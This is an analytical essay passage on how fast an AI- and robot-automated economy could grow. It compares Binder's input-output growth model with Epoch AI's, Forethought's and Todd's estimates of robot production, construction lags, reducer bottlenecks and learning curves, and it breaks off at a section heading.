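When Binder made both robots and computing ten times as expensive in the model, growth fell by more than two-fifths, to 0.46 a year, and the doubling time rose from about 11 months to 18. These results don't support Binder's claim, in an essay for a general audience, that a tenfold increase "would not impact the growth rate significantly", though they do support the weaker claim that growth could still be far faster than today's with expensive robots.

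### From free labour to the headline result

The table shows how each additional cost changes Binder's growth rates. These are continuous yearly rates that assume everything is reinvested, so people's consumption would lower them.

| Costs included | Current | Full production | Emergency | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
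| Costlier mining and energy as well | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery lags as well | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Doubling time with all costs | 1.5 years | 1.3 years | 1.2 years | 9 months |

The main estimate is therefore growth of 0.59 to 0.95 a year, which would double output in about nine to 14 months. The mining and energy adjustment allows for poorer ores and some replacement of fossil fuels. An economy that ran entirely on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years to double.

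Construction lags reduce growth because materials in an unfinished building produce nothing. If a building takes τ years to enter service, an economy growing at rate g will be e^(gτ) times larger by the time the building opens. Builders therefore have to commit e^(gτ) times as much material, relative to current output, as they would if buildings appeared instantly. The equation accounts for this by multiplying the entries for buildings in B by e^(gτ). Since g now appears on both sides, the computer starts with a trial value, solves for g, and repeats with each new value until g stops changing.

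Lags reduce growth less than one might expect, because a delay matters less when growth is slower. In the two-industry economy without wear, a three-month wait for every new machine reduces growth from 100% to 82% a year, and a one-year wait reduces it to 57%.

The lag in Binder's model is the average time that materials wait for a project to be finished. This is about half the length of the project, because builders pour the foundations long before they install the last machine. The headline result assumes a lag of six months for structures, which implies a one-year project, and one month for equipment. These assumptions are optimistic by present standards, though not impossible. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla's in Shanghai took 168 days.

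Growth stays fast even with longer lags. At emergency utilisation, before the mining and energy adjustment, growth is 0.59 a year with a one-year lag for structures and 0.48 with a two-year lag, which corresponds to projects that take about four years. Even at 0.48, the economy would double in under a year and a half. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder set a separate lag for each industry and got 0.68 a year, slightly more than the 0.63 from a comparable version with only two lags.

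### Other countries and finer detail

To check whether American industry is unusually well suited to copying itself, Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for the United States and 17 other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Ireland and the United Kingdom had the highest rates, but he attributes these to faulty data. Without those two countries, rates at current utilisation range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54.

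The American rate is 0.54 here, rather than 0.61, because the international tables have only 45 industries, and merging industries hides the differences between those that need little capital and those that need a lot. The test shows that the American result is typical of rich countries, but Germany's rate of 0.39 leaves less room for reductions from robots, mining and lags. If these reduced it by the same proportion as the American rate, Germany's doubling time would be about 2.4 years. The comparison doesn't include China, which installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots.

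The data for the 398 American industries are also less detailed than they appear, because the capital accounts cover only about 70 broad industries. Each narrower industry is assigned the average capital per dollar of output of the broad industry it belongs to. If makers of a specialised machine need far more capital than other machinery makers, or take much longer to expand, the average does not show it. This matters most for products such as chipmaking equipment, which come from a few firms with long supply chains.

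Other simplifications make the result too low. The 2017 data include the costs of things only human workers need, such as lunches for a mining crew, management offices and drivers' cabs. The data also come from factories designed for human workers, and a factory designed for robots could need less equipment.

The agreement between Binder's figure and Forethought's is weaker support than it appears. Forethought credits Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the estimate based on factory capital, and both calculations use the same government's accounts. They also rely on different assumptions to reach a year. Forethought relies on AI making factories two to four times as productive, whereas Binder assumes no such gain and attributes much of the speed to longer working hours.

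### Earlier models of machine labour

Economists had found similar growth rates before anyone tried to calculate them from industrial data. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) models an economy in which computers become able to do human jobs. In the model, this raises the annual growth of world output from 4.3% to 45% and cuts its doubling time from 16 years to 18 months.

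The resemblance to Binder's result is partly a coincidence. In Hanson's model, doubling the machine workforce along with all other capital raises output by only 71%, so more machines alone can't sustain growth. Most of the speed comes from the price of computers, which he assumed would keep halving every two years. With his chosen values, the growth rate after the change is:

(a + 0.27p)/0.23

Here a is general technical progress, 1% a year, and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper, about 35% a year. These values give growth of 45% a year. If computers stopped getting cheaper, p would be zero and growth would return to 4.3%. Binder's growth rates do not depend on such progress.

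Hanson's result also depends on how much work people keep. If human labour still earns 5% of income, down from 25% before the change, the doubling time is 27 months. The model leaves out wear and construction time, which would both slow growth further.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed models of this kind. In the simplest one, machines can do everything people can:

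Y = AK + BL

Y is output, K is capital, L is human labour and B is how much each worker produces. A is "how many machines a machine can build per year", or one divided by the payback time. (A and B are single numbers here, unlike the tables in Binder's equation.) Capital therefore follows the s/P growth formula given earlier, and human labour accounts for a shrinking share of output. Economists call this an AK model, and Binder's method is in effect a way to measure A from industrial data.

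Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would greatly raise growth under almost any standard assumptions. They are less sure about automating research alone, which might speed up growth only temporarily if people still had to do the physical work. They don't estimate how likely either is.

### Why most economists expect a few percentage points

As an example of the usual forecast, Binder's essay cites a widely cited 2024 analysis by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu. It predicted that AI would add about 1% to US GDP over a decade, and Binder says it essentially assumes AI's abilities will stay at their 2023 level. If physical output instead grew at a rate of 0.59 a year and nothing slowed it down, it would increase 365-fold in ten years.

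Whether machines can do all the work or only part of it can explain a gap that large, but wear, construction lags and the price of robots can't. The earlier example, in which doubling capital raised output by 26%, used a textbook formula where output is proportional to K^a. Here K is capital and a is capital's share of income, which rises as machines take over more of the work.

| Capital's share (a) | Output after capital doubles | Output after capital grows 1,000-fold | Output per machine at that point |
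|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.26 times | 10 times | 1% of the original |
| Two thirds | 1.59 times | 100 times | 10% |
| 95% | 1.93 times | 710 times | 71% |
| 100% | 2 times | 1,000 times | 100% |

Even if capital's share of income rose from one third to two thirds, which would greatly change how people earn a living, growth would still fade without new technology. After ten doublings of capital, a machine would take ten times as long to pay for itself. With a capital share of 95%, growth would slow only slightly over the same ten doublings. Trammell and Korinek use this value for a fully automated economy in which natural resources earn the other 5%. Economists' forecasts of slow growth from AI that does some human work can therefore be consistent with Binder's forecast of annual doubling from machines that do all of it.

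The formula assumes that more machines can partly make up for whatever machines can't do. Some economists think this is too optimistic. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) argues that "weak links", the tasks that improve slowly, would limit growth even as automation spread.

Critics also object to the bottom row. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* points out that earlier forecasts of explosive growth, including Tom Davidson's, rely on AK models. It forecasts a large acceleration from AI, but one that differs from those earlier forecasts by orders of magnitude. The objection still applies to Binder's more detailed model, because each of its 398 industries can double its output by doubling its inputs. A more sympathetic review, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), also warns that the models extend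 far beyond the conditions in which anyone has seen them work.

Constant returns to scale are a reasonable assumption for a company that can hire workers for a second plant. But nobody has observed an economy in which machines do all the work, so there is no record of what would run short instead of labor.

### Physical output and GDP

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Binder counts physical output, while most economists forecast real GDP, which weights the growth of each good by how much people spend on it. When automation makes a good cheap, its weight can shrink as its quantity rises sharply. Trammell goes as far as to say that "real GDP is not a quantity" in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*.

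Manufacturing made up 10.3% of US GDP in 2022. Suppose factory output grew at a continuous rate of 59% a year, doubling every 14 months, while the rest of the economy did not grow. If the prices of manufactured goods fell just fast enough to keep manufacturing's share of GDP constant, GDP would grow at about 6% a year. In practice, heavy investment would probably raise industry's share, and GDP would grow faster. Even so, *Explosive growth from AI automation* defines explosive growth as growth in world output of at least 30% a year, and an industrial explosion could continue for some time before growth reached that rate.

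The growth rates also don't show how likely full automation is. In Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. That estimate is a judgement based on arguments about technology, regulation and much else, and it can't be derived from an input-output table.

The tables also can't give a date. Models that give one need a separate forecast of how quickly AI will take over tasks. Epoch AI's GATE model includes such a forecast, and its default scenario had the world economy growing by 23% in 2027. On the podcast *Techno Prophets Try Macroeconomics*, two economists discussing the model describe themselves as "practically falling out of our chairs". Binder's rate would apply only after the economy had shifted towards heavy industry, with machinery's share of output about 16 times what it is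 now.

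## How long the first doublings would take

Binder's growth rates of 59% to 95% a year apply to an economy that has already automated its work and shifted towards making equipment. The first doublings would start from an economy that relies on human workers, makes a few tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and produces mainly for consumers. They would take longer than later doublings, and people would do much of the work.

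### People working under AI direction

AI-directed human labour, in which people do the physical work and AI advises and plans, could begin while robots are still clumsy. An AI system could use recordings from workers' phones to find where a factory loses time, then rearrange the work. Forethought also expects many people to move into manual work once AI can do their desk jobs.

Forethought estimates that these changes together could raise physical output about tenfold. It multiplies a factor of 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run organisations and 2 for more manual workers, then rounds the product of 12 down to 10.

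The factor for workers comes from studies of how much output varies within a firm. In one study of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the average. A worker three standard deviations above the mean, about one in 700, would produce 1.6 times the average, and a similar study implies 1.9 times. Forethought therefore assumes that AI advice would bring the average worker close to the very best, or that AI would find methods nobody uses yet. Advice can make up for some lack of experience, but not for a lack of strength or dexterity.

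For organisations, Forethought uses three papers on how much productivity differs between firms. They imply that a firm two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as average. Forethought doesn't use three standard deviations because AI could not quickly improve a firm's equipment without advanced robots. The last factor is a guess that isn't based on any study, and it requires the number of people doing manual work to double.

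Multiplying the three factors overstates the gain. Productive firms often have better workers, so the first two factors overlap. The existing machines would also have to handle all the extra work. In the textbook production formula, with capital earning a third of income, doubling labour without adding equipment raises output by only 59%.

| How the factors combine | Gain in output |
|---|---|
| Simple multiplication | 12 times |
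| Organisation makes labour and equipment more productive, the other two factors add only labour | 7.6 times |
| All three factors add only labour | 5.2 times |
| As in the row above, but the firm factor already includes better workers | 3.3 times |

Extra workers could run idle machines at night and on weekends. But Binder's utilisation figures suggest that running American plants without a break would only slightly more than double their output. To produce more than that, industry would need more machines or faster ones.

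A gain of three to eight times would still amount to two or three doublings of output, but it would happen only once. It matters for a robotic take-off mainly because it could provide labour to build the first robot factories and the power stations and steelworks that go with them.

### Robot output and prices

Epoch AI estimated how many robots of each type the world made in 2025 and how fast yearly production had grown since 2022.

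| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The quadruped trend is more reliable than the humanoid one because customers already use four-legged robots for inspection and security. Humanoid production started from a few hundred robots a year, and most buyers wanted them for research or publicity.

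Humanoid production kept growing quickly in 2026. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says Counterpoint later counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter and 38,000 over the first nine months. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total for 2026 will be about 54,000. That is 3.4 times the figure in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, and corresponds to doubling every seven months. In April, TrendForce's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Surge 94% in 2026* (2026) had forecast that Chinese output would not quite double that year.

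Other counts for the first half of 2026 range widely. TechNode (2026) gives 19,100, while Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) cites nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report a Chinese industry body's count of more than 40,000 for China alone. One likely reason is that firms define humanoids differently, since some of the robots counted have arms but roll on wheels. Production is therefore uncertain by about a factor of two, or one doubling. The growth rate is less uncertain. Among the counts that come with a figure for an earlier period, the two lower ones, TechNode's and Counterpoint's, imply a doubling time of about six months, and IDC's implies five.

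Few of these robots do industrial work. Counterpoint attributes more than 60% of shipments to entertainment, research and collecting training data, and only 13% to manufacturing. The manufacturing share is about 2,900 robots in six months, compared with more than 600,000 industrial robots installed worldwide each year.

Prices are already lower than many older estimates. In 2025, 18,000 humanoids brought in about $440 million, or $24,000 each, according to IDC figures reported by CGTN (2026). AgiBot, the largest maker, had revenue of nearly $300 million in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). It shipped 9,700 humanoids in that period, so their average price was at most $31,000. The cheapest humanoids cost far less. Daily Maverick mentions one at under $1,600, although it is designed to interact with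 people rather than to work.

These averages are close to the $30,000 that Binder assumes for a robot body, but they don't confirm his assumption, because his robot does the work of four people and many of the robots sold so far are small models for shows and laboratories. Larger models built for work may keep the average price up even as each model gets cheaper. In a Morgan Stanley forecast carried by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), Chinese makers sell 446,000 humanoids in 2030 in a market worth $15 billion, or about $34,000 per robot.

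### Factories and gearboxes

Epoch AI also asked how fast robot production could grow if demand jumped suddenly because robots had become able to do most manual jobs. Money would then be plentiful, but manufacturers would still have to wait for factories and parts.

A company in a hurry can build a robot factory in China in six to nine months, though 10 to 12 months is more common. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, so converting an old one is often faster. Ford converted a three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol to electric cars in eight to ten months.

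Output can rise faster inside a factory that already exists. The American company Figure reports that its plant went from one humanoid a day to one an hour in under 120 days. Figure calls this a 24-fold increase, which is true only if the plant runs around the clock; with a single eight-hour shift, the increase would be eightfold. Figure had prepared partly by redesigning the robot. According to its *BotQ*, the previous model relied on many parts that machine tools had to cut slowly from solid metal, which suits a prototype but not mass production.

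Reducers, the compact gearboxes in a robot's joints, are the scarcest parts. Epoch AI's typical humanoid uses six planetary reducers, mainly in joints that carry a lot of weight, and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so either type would limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year. In practice the limit is lower, because other machines need reducers too. Strain wave reducers would limit production to 1 million humanoids a year, torque sensors and precise position sensors to 1.25 million, and servo motors to 4.5 million. Cameras, batteries and wiring are plentiful.

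When Epoch AI published these figures, the ceiling was about 30 times humanoid output. By the third quarter of 2026, output had reached a rate of 64,000 a year, and the ceiling was eight times output. At the year's pace of growth, makers would reach the ceiling in the first half of 2028 unless suppliers expanded.

Epoch AI expects production of reducers to expand, since Chinese suppliers are investing heavily. Existing plans are consistent with four times as much output by 2030, and a sudden surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. More dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand, and if other makers copied this, each robot might need three times as many reducers.

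If the shock came at the end of 2027, Epoch AI thinks production could reach these yearly rates by the end of 2030:

| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Only if things go very well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | About 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Humanoid makers would spend much of 2028 building factories, which would leave only about two years of rapid growth. Without a demand shock, market researchers expect much lower production. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030, and TechNode reports a forecast of 500,000. If Epoch AI's plausible range is right, a demand shock would therefore raise production in 2030 to about 10 to 20 times these forecasts.

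### Wartime comparisons

Epoch AI looked at wars to see how much a shock can speed up production. For each product, it compared the factor by which output grew each year before and after the war created new demand. It concludes that shocks made this factor 1.4 to 2.2 times as large "in the most comparable cases".

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | After divided by before |
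|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.24 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.74 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.45 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | 4.65 |
| FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Two of the six cases fall outside the range. Synthetic rubber is far above it, and FPV drones, which a pilot steers through an on-board camera, are below it.

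Despite their label, the drone figures may describe the whole drone market. Their growth rate of 32% a year is close to Epoch AI's trend of 29% a year for drones of all kinds. It is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's statement that makers of FPV drones grew from small workshops to producing more than 2 million drones a year.

Synthetic rubber is a stronger precedent for rapid growth in humanoid robots, because its production also started from almost nothing and then grew more than fourfold a year. But the industry took four years to build, even with government money and wartime urgency.

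Leaving out these two cases makes the forecasts look more certain than they are. Epoch AI says a shock would lead to doubling times of 10 to 16 months for arms, wheeled robots and drones. Applying the factors of 1.4 and 2.2 to its own trends gives 8 to 20 months. Including all six cases widens the range to about 5 to 32 months.

The ratio itself is also weak because it depends on how fast output was growing beforehand. American tank production grew faster than fighter production during the war, but its ratio is lower because it had already been growing fast. Humanoid production was growing more than threefold a year in 2026, faster than wartime fighter production, so it isn't obvious that a shock would double its growth. Epoch AI allows for this by assuming the doubling time lengthens to nine months before the shock. From a rate of 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027, the wartime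 ratios then give 10 to 30 million by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's estimate based on factories and reducers is lower.

In wartime, governments could order factories to change what they made. Robot makers would lack that power, but they might have more money, because a machine that replaced most manual labour would be worth more than any product in the table.

### A billion robots from car factories

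Benjamin Todd gives a much faster estimate in *How quickly could robots scale up?* Carmakers build about 90 million cars a year, weighing about 1.5 tonnes each, while a humanoid robot weighs about 80 kg. If half of the mass that goes into cars could go into robots instead, the industry could make roughly a billion robots a year. Todd thinks the conversion might take less than five years, given that carmakers switched to making planes and tanks within a few years during the Second World War.

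Todd expects robots to become cheap enough to justify this. If costs fall by a fifth with each doubling of output, a thousandfold increase in output would cut the price from $100,000 to about $10,000. Because a robot contains about a tenth of the material in a car, he thinks it might eventually cost $2,000. The average price is already below $100,000, which makes the lower prices easier to reach. At $10,000, a robot that worked around the clock for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour, plus maintenance, electricity and computing.

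However, mass is a poor guide to what a factory can produce. Epoch AI estimates that a humanoid plant makes about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, while car plants make about 0.1 cars. At that rate, converting every car plant in the world would yield about 80 million humanoids a year, less than a tenth of Todd's figure. The humanoid estimate is based on one early plant's targets, and output per square foot might rise with experience, but it would have to be more than ten times the estimate to reach a billion humanoids a year.

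Parts are a bigger obstacle. A billion of Epoch AI's humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers a year, 2,000 times current production. To reach that in five years, suppliers would have to double their output every five and a half months. A reader of Todd's post similarly objects that car plants depend on whole regions of suppliers and that precise multi-jointed machines are still largely made by hand. The reader estimates 20 years.

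Todd acknowledges that the timeline is uncertain. If carmakers can't convert their plants and output doubles each year, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years. One estimate in the interview with Cotra and Lee is that getting from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cost-effective robots would take 10 to 20 years. But Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the scale-up 2 to 10 times faster than past ones, partly because robots could build factories day and night.

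### Changing what the economy makes

An automated economy would need more than robots. In the second part of his series, Binder asks how long today's American economy would take to reach the fastest-growing mix of industries, starting from the day machines can do all work.

The mix matters because most existing capital doesn't help make more capital. Suppose the earlier economy of steelworks and workshops, whose 300 machines build 300 more each year, also has 3,000 machines that make food, clothes and other things for people. If consumption stays the same, nothing wears out, and every new machine goes to the steelworks and workshops, those two industries double every eight months. But the total number of machines takes two and a half years to double from 3,300 to 6,600. The second doubling takes one year and the third takes ten months.

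Binder first uses an equation to describe an automated sector that the rest of the economy helps to build:

dK/dt = gK + iY

K is the sector's capital, g is its growth rate, Y is the output of the existing economy and i is the share of that output invested in the new sector. If each unit of yearly output needs k units of capital, total output has doubled when K reaches kY. Solving the equation gives the time this takes:

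T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/i)

Because of the logarithm, halving the initial investment delays the result by only about one doubling time of the new sector. The United States invests about 13% of GDP in buildings, equipment and other physical capital. If all of that went to the automated sector, the economy would double in about five years. If the sector received only 0.1% of GDP, the doubling would take about 12 years.

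The full model divides the economy into 71 industries. At each moment, an imaginary planner decides how much each industry produces, up to its capacity, and how much new capital each one gets. The planner can invest only what is left after industry has used its materials, replaced worn-out equipment and supplied people with as much as they consume today. A computer finds the plan that brings the economy to its fastest-growing mix of industries soonest.

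Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the United States makes little of them compared with what fast growth requires. Energy takes the longest to double, because power stations need a lot of capital and energy is already a large part of the economy, which leaves less room to expand. Binder therefore treats the output of utilities, mainly electricity and gas, as the best single measure of the economy's size.

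| Assumptions, with no construction lag | First doubling of energy output | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current utilisation | 4.1 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| Robots and computing at full cost, current utilisation | 4.3 years | 1.9 years | 1.5 years |
| Robots and computing at full cost, emergency utilisation | 2.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 years |

The cost of robots barely matters here, but running plants around the clock saves almost two years. That advantage might take time to arrive because the model starts with almost no robots, so people would have to staff the extra shifts at first. Former office workers directed by AI could do this if enough of them were willing to work nights in a factory.

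Binder also tested whether the planner could speed things up by dismantling some of the country's $50 trillion of existing buildings and equipment for other uses. This saved a few months at most. Most of the surplus is in housing, shops and offices, which are of little use for making steel, and much of the rest supplies goods that people still want. Todd's wartime example differs because carmakers then largely stopped making cars for civilians. Converting car plants might greatly increase the supply of robots, but it wouldn't provide the power stations.

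### Delays and saving

The planner in these calculations saves far more than any real economy does. In the fastest case, investment exceeds 60% of output by the second year and reaches nearly 90% by the fourth, while consumption doesn't rise. The calculations also assume that new plants start work immediately. Binder therefore added construction lags and limits on saving, while assuming emergency utilisation.

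| Limit on saving | Construction lag | First doubling of energy output | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 30% | None | 3.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 years | Over 3.3 years |

Lags affect the first doubling more than the second, partly because the model starts with no projects under way and so adds no capacity until the first lag has passed. A real economy would already have power stations and factories half built. Saving more than about 70% hardly helps, because industry can't make equipment any faster.

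Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling. This is closer to the fastest possible time than to a forecast, because the planner knows what every industry will need years ahead. Real investors would have to guess, and some would wait to see whether the robots worked. The figures also cover only the United States, with its trade balance fixed. A country that already made more steel and machinery would start nearer to the fastest-growing mix of industries.

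### What each approach leaves out

Binder finds his results broadly consistent with Epoch AI's. At emergency utilisation, his model passes 20 million robots in about the fourth year. If humanoid makers reached 5 to 10 million robots a year after three years, a rate Epoch AI considers plausible, and then tripled it in the fourth, they would have made roughly 14 to 27 million in total.

The agreement between the two calculations is encouraging, but they describe different situations. Epoch AI assumes ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers, and mostly leaves out robots that build robots. This is reasonable for the first years, because there would be too few robots to replace most workers. Robot density figures imply that the world has about 330 million manufacturing workers. Even if each humanoid did the work of four people, the robots made by the end of Epoch AI's third year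 could replace only about a tenth of them. After that, the omission matters more, because robots could staff new reducer plants and build factories at night, so growth might not slow as labour became scarce. Epoch AI also doesn't calculate how much steel or electricity the robots' users would need to expand the rest of industry.

Binder includes those industries, but his model has machines doing every job from the first day, so it leaves out the years when robots can do only some jobs. It also can't show a shortage of reducers, because it counts them as a small part of a broad machinery industry that can expand as a whole. If one essential part took three years to become plentiful, the first doubling would take longer than his tables show.

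The estimates could instead be too long. By the time AI could do all the work, industry might already have shifted towards machinery and power, which would shorten the transition. Human workers directed by AI could also begin building before there were many robots.

In Binder's model, the first doubling takes 4.3 years if half of output is saved and the lag is half a year. Adding about a year to build the first robot factories means the doubling would end a little over five years after robots can do all physical work. The extra year is a rough allowance, not a result of either model, and it assumes that robot makers build factories quickly, as in China, and that reducer suppliers keep up.

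## Whether growth would speed up, and where physics stops it

In calculating growth rates, Binder assumes that an automated economy makes steel, machines and buildings the way American industry did in 2017. If industry found cheaper ways to build its own equipment, each doubling could take less time than the last. Binder expects the assumption of unchanged technology to fail within a few doublings, because AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones by then.

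### Learning curves

A learning curve relates how much of a product industry has made to how far its unit cost has fallen. In 1936 Theodore Wright observed that cost tends to fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total ever made, doubles. As a formula, Wright's law is:

cost = c × Q^(−b)

Q is cumulative production, c is the cost of the first unit and b measures how steeply cost falls. Solar panels have become about 20% cheaper with each doubling, which makes b about 0.32. At that rate, cost halves after roughly three doublings.

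If a factory and its robots cost half as much to build but still produce the same output, the payback time halves and the growth rate doubles.

Suppose that an automated economy doubles in one year at first, and that its growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the three after that take three months each. The total time for all future doublings is:

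3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 6 years

The numbers in brackets add up to 2, so the total is two years if the growth rate doubles after every doubling of output, and ten years if it doubles after every five. This assumes that costs fall in steps. If they fell smoothly, the six years would shrink to 4.3.

| Fall in cost per doubling | Doublings needed to halve cost | Sum of all doubling times | Example |
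|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 years | An investment firm's estimate for robots |
| 21% | 3 | 6 years | Solar panels, approximately |
| 13% | 5 | 10 years | The slowest of a group of mostly electrical industries |
| 7% | 10 | 20 years | The slowest energy and chemical industries |

Forethought collected the figures for other industries because it found no trustworthy ones for robots. It concludes that the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. Under Moore's law, the rapid improvement of computer chips, a fifth of a doubling halved the cost, but Forethought treats that entry in its table as an outlier.

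### Why the sum can't be a forecast

The formula gives infinite output at the end of the six years, so it must break down before then, as the equation for software progress does. One reason is that new equipment can't start producing immediately. The concrete for a cheaper factory still takes time to harden, and a silicon wafer now spends about 90 days in an advanced chip plant.

If a is the growth rate an economy would have without delays, and τ is the average time between committing materials and getting output from them, the actual growth rate g satisfies:

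g = a × e^(−gτ)

Delays reduce growth only slightly when it is slow, but when it is fast, g rises only with the logarithm of a, so further cost reductions raise g by less and less. The table applies this to the six-year example, with an average delay of half a year.

| Doublings | Time for each, without delay | Time for each, with half-year delay | Total time so far, with delay |
|---|---|---|---|
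| 1 to 3 | 12 months | 15.7 months | 3.9 years |
| 4 to 6 | 6 months | 9.4 months | 6.3 years |
| 7 to 9 | 3 months | 6 months | 7.8 years |
| 10 to 12 | 6 weeks | 4.1 months | 8.8 years |
| 13 to 15 | 3 weeks | 3 months | 9.5 years |

Growth still accelerates, but output never becomes infinite. By the fifteenth doubling, costs have fallen to a sixteenth of their starting level, but the doubling time only to about a fifth.

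Delays would probably shrink too. In the third part of his series, Binder assumes that AGI would remove all regulatory delays and build at the fastest speeds anyone has demonstrated, with robot crews working day and night. He still leaves time for hardening concrete, curing furnace linings and fixing faults in new chip plants.

The size of the Earth sets another limit. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the planet. Forethought calculates that 5% of this could run 10^14 humanoid robots, if each used 100 watts like a human body. That is a billion times as many as companies had built when Forethought wrote. If learning continued until there were that many robots, the doubling time would fall from a year to a few days on Forethought's cautious assumption of five doublings per halving of cost, and to a few hours on its middle assumption of three. With one doubling per halving, it would fall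 to less than a second, which no physical process could achieve.

Even the cautious result is probably too fast, because it combines a one-year initial doubling time for an entire industrial system with a billionfold expansion from a tiny stock of humanoids. The world already uses about 18 trillion watts, so growing to use 5% of the sunlight would be a 550-fold increase, or about nine doublings instead of 30. On the middle assumption, nine doublings would shorten the doubling time to about six weeks. Machines that did more work per watt would leave room for further growth, but industry could still run short of sunlight long before learning shortened doubling times to hours.

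### How good the cost data are

The investment firm in the table is ARK Invest, which has not published the raw data behind its robot estimate. Other forecasts of robot costs take their learning rate from solar power. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that costs fall 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. Starting from 100,000 humanoids, 16.6 doublings would make robots 97.5% cheaper. Todd uses the same rate but notes that estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%. If these rates applied to the whole economy in the example above, the total would be less than three years at 40% and about 27 years at 5%.

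Some evidence from other complex hardware supports a rate near 20%. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 study of rocket launches, finds that the cost per kilogram fell 0.34% with each 1% rise in the total payload sent to space, or 21% with each doubling. The fit is close, especially since 2000. But rockets and robots have little in common beyond their complexity, and recent humanoid prices are a poor guide to the rate for robots because the mix of models keeps changing.

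However good the learning curve for robots, they are such a small part of Binder's fastest-growing economy that even free robots and computing would raise its growth only slightly. To double the growth rate, industry would also have to halve the cost of steelworks, power stations and factory buildings. Forethought acknowledges that any kind of equipment with a slower learning curve could hold back the rest. Energy is a likely example, since some energy industries needed ten doublings to halve their costs.

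Established industries also have far more production experience. Humanoid makers started so recently that they can double their cumulative output within a year. Steelmakers have been producing for generations, so even a record year adds only a small percentage to their total. Wright's law therefore predicts that early in a take-off, costs will fall quickly for robots but slowly for the heavy equipment that matters more.

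It is also unclear what causes the cost reductions. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six proposed laws on the past costs of 62 technologies and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts. Another of the six was a generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) explains that the two laws are hard to tell apart because cumulative production usually grows at a fairly steady rate over time.

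In a take-off, the two laws would give very different results. Suppose that an industry's cumulative production has doubled every two years and its costs have fallen by 20% each time. If production caused the fall, doubling cumulative production every three months would cut costs by 59% in a year. If the fall came from general progress over time, costs would still drop by only 11% a year.

Data from the Second World War can help separate these causes, because military demand raised production for reasons unrelated to cost. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) used a large collection of this data and found that experience and outside progress contributed roughly equally. If only half of a solar-style learning curve comes from production, costs halve after about six doublings instead of three, and the six-year total becomes 12.

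This correction may be too large for an automated economy. Outside progress comes partly from research, which AI researchers could also speed up. During the war, factories suddenly produced more while science continued at a human pace.

### Faster growth without new inventions

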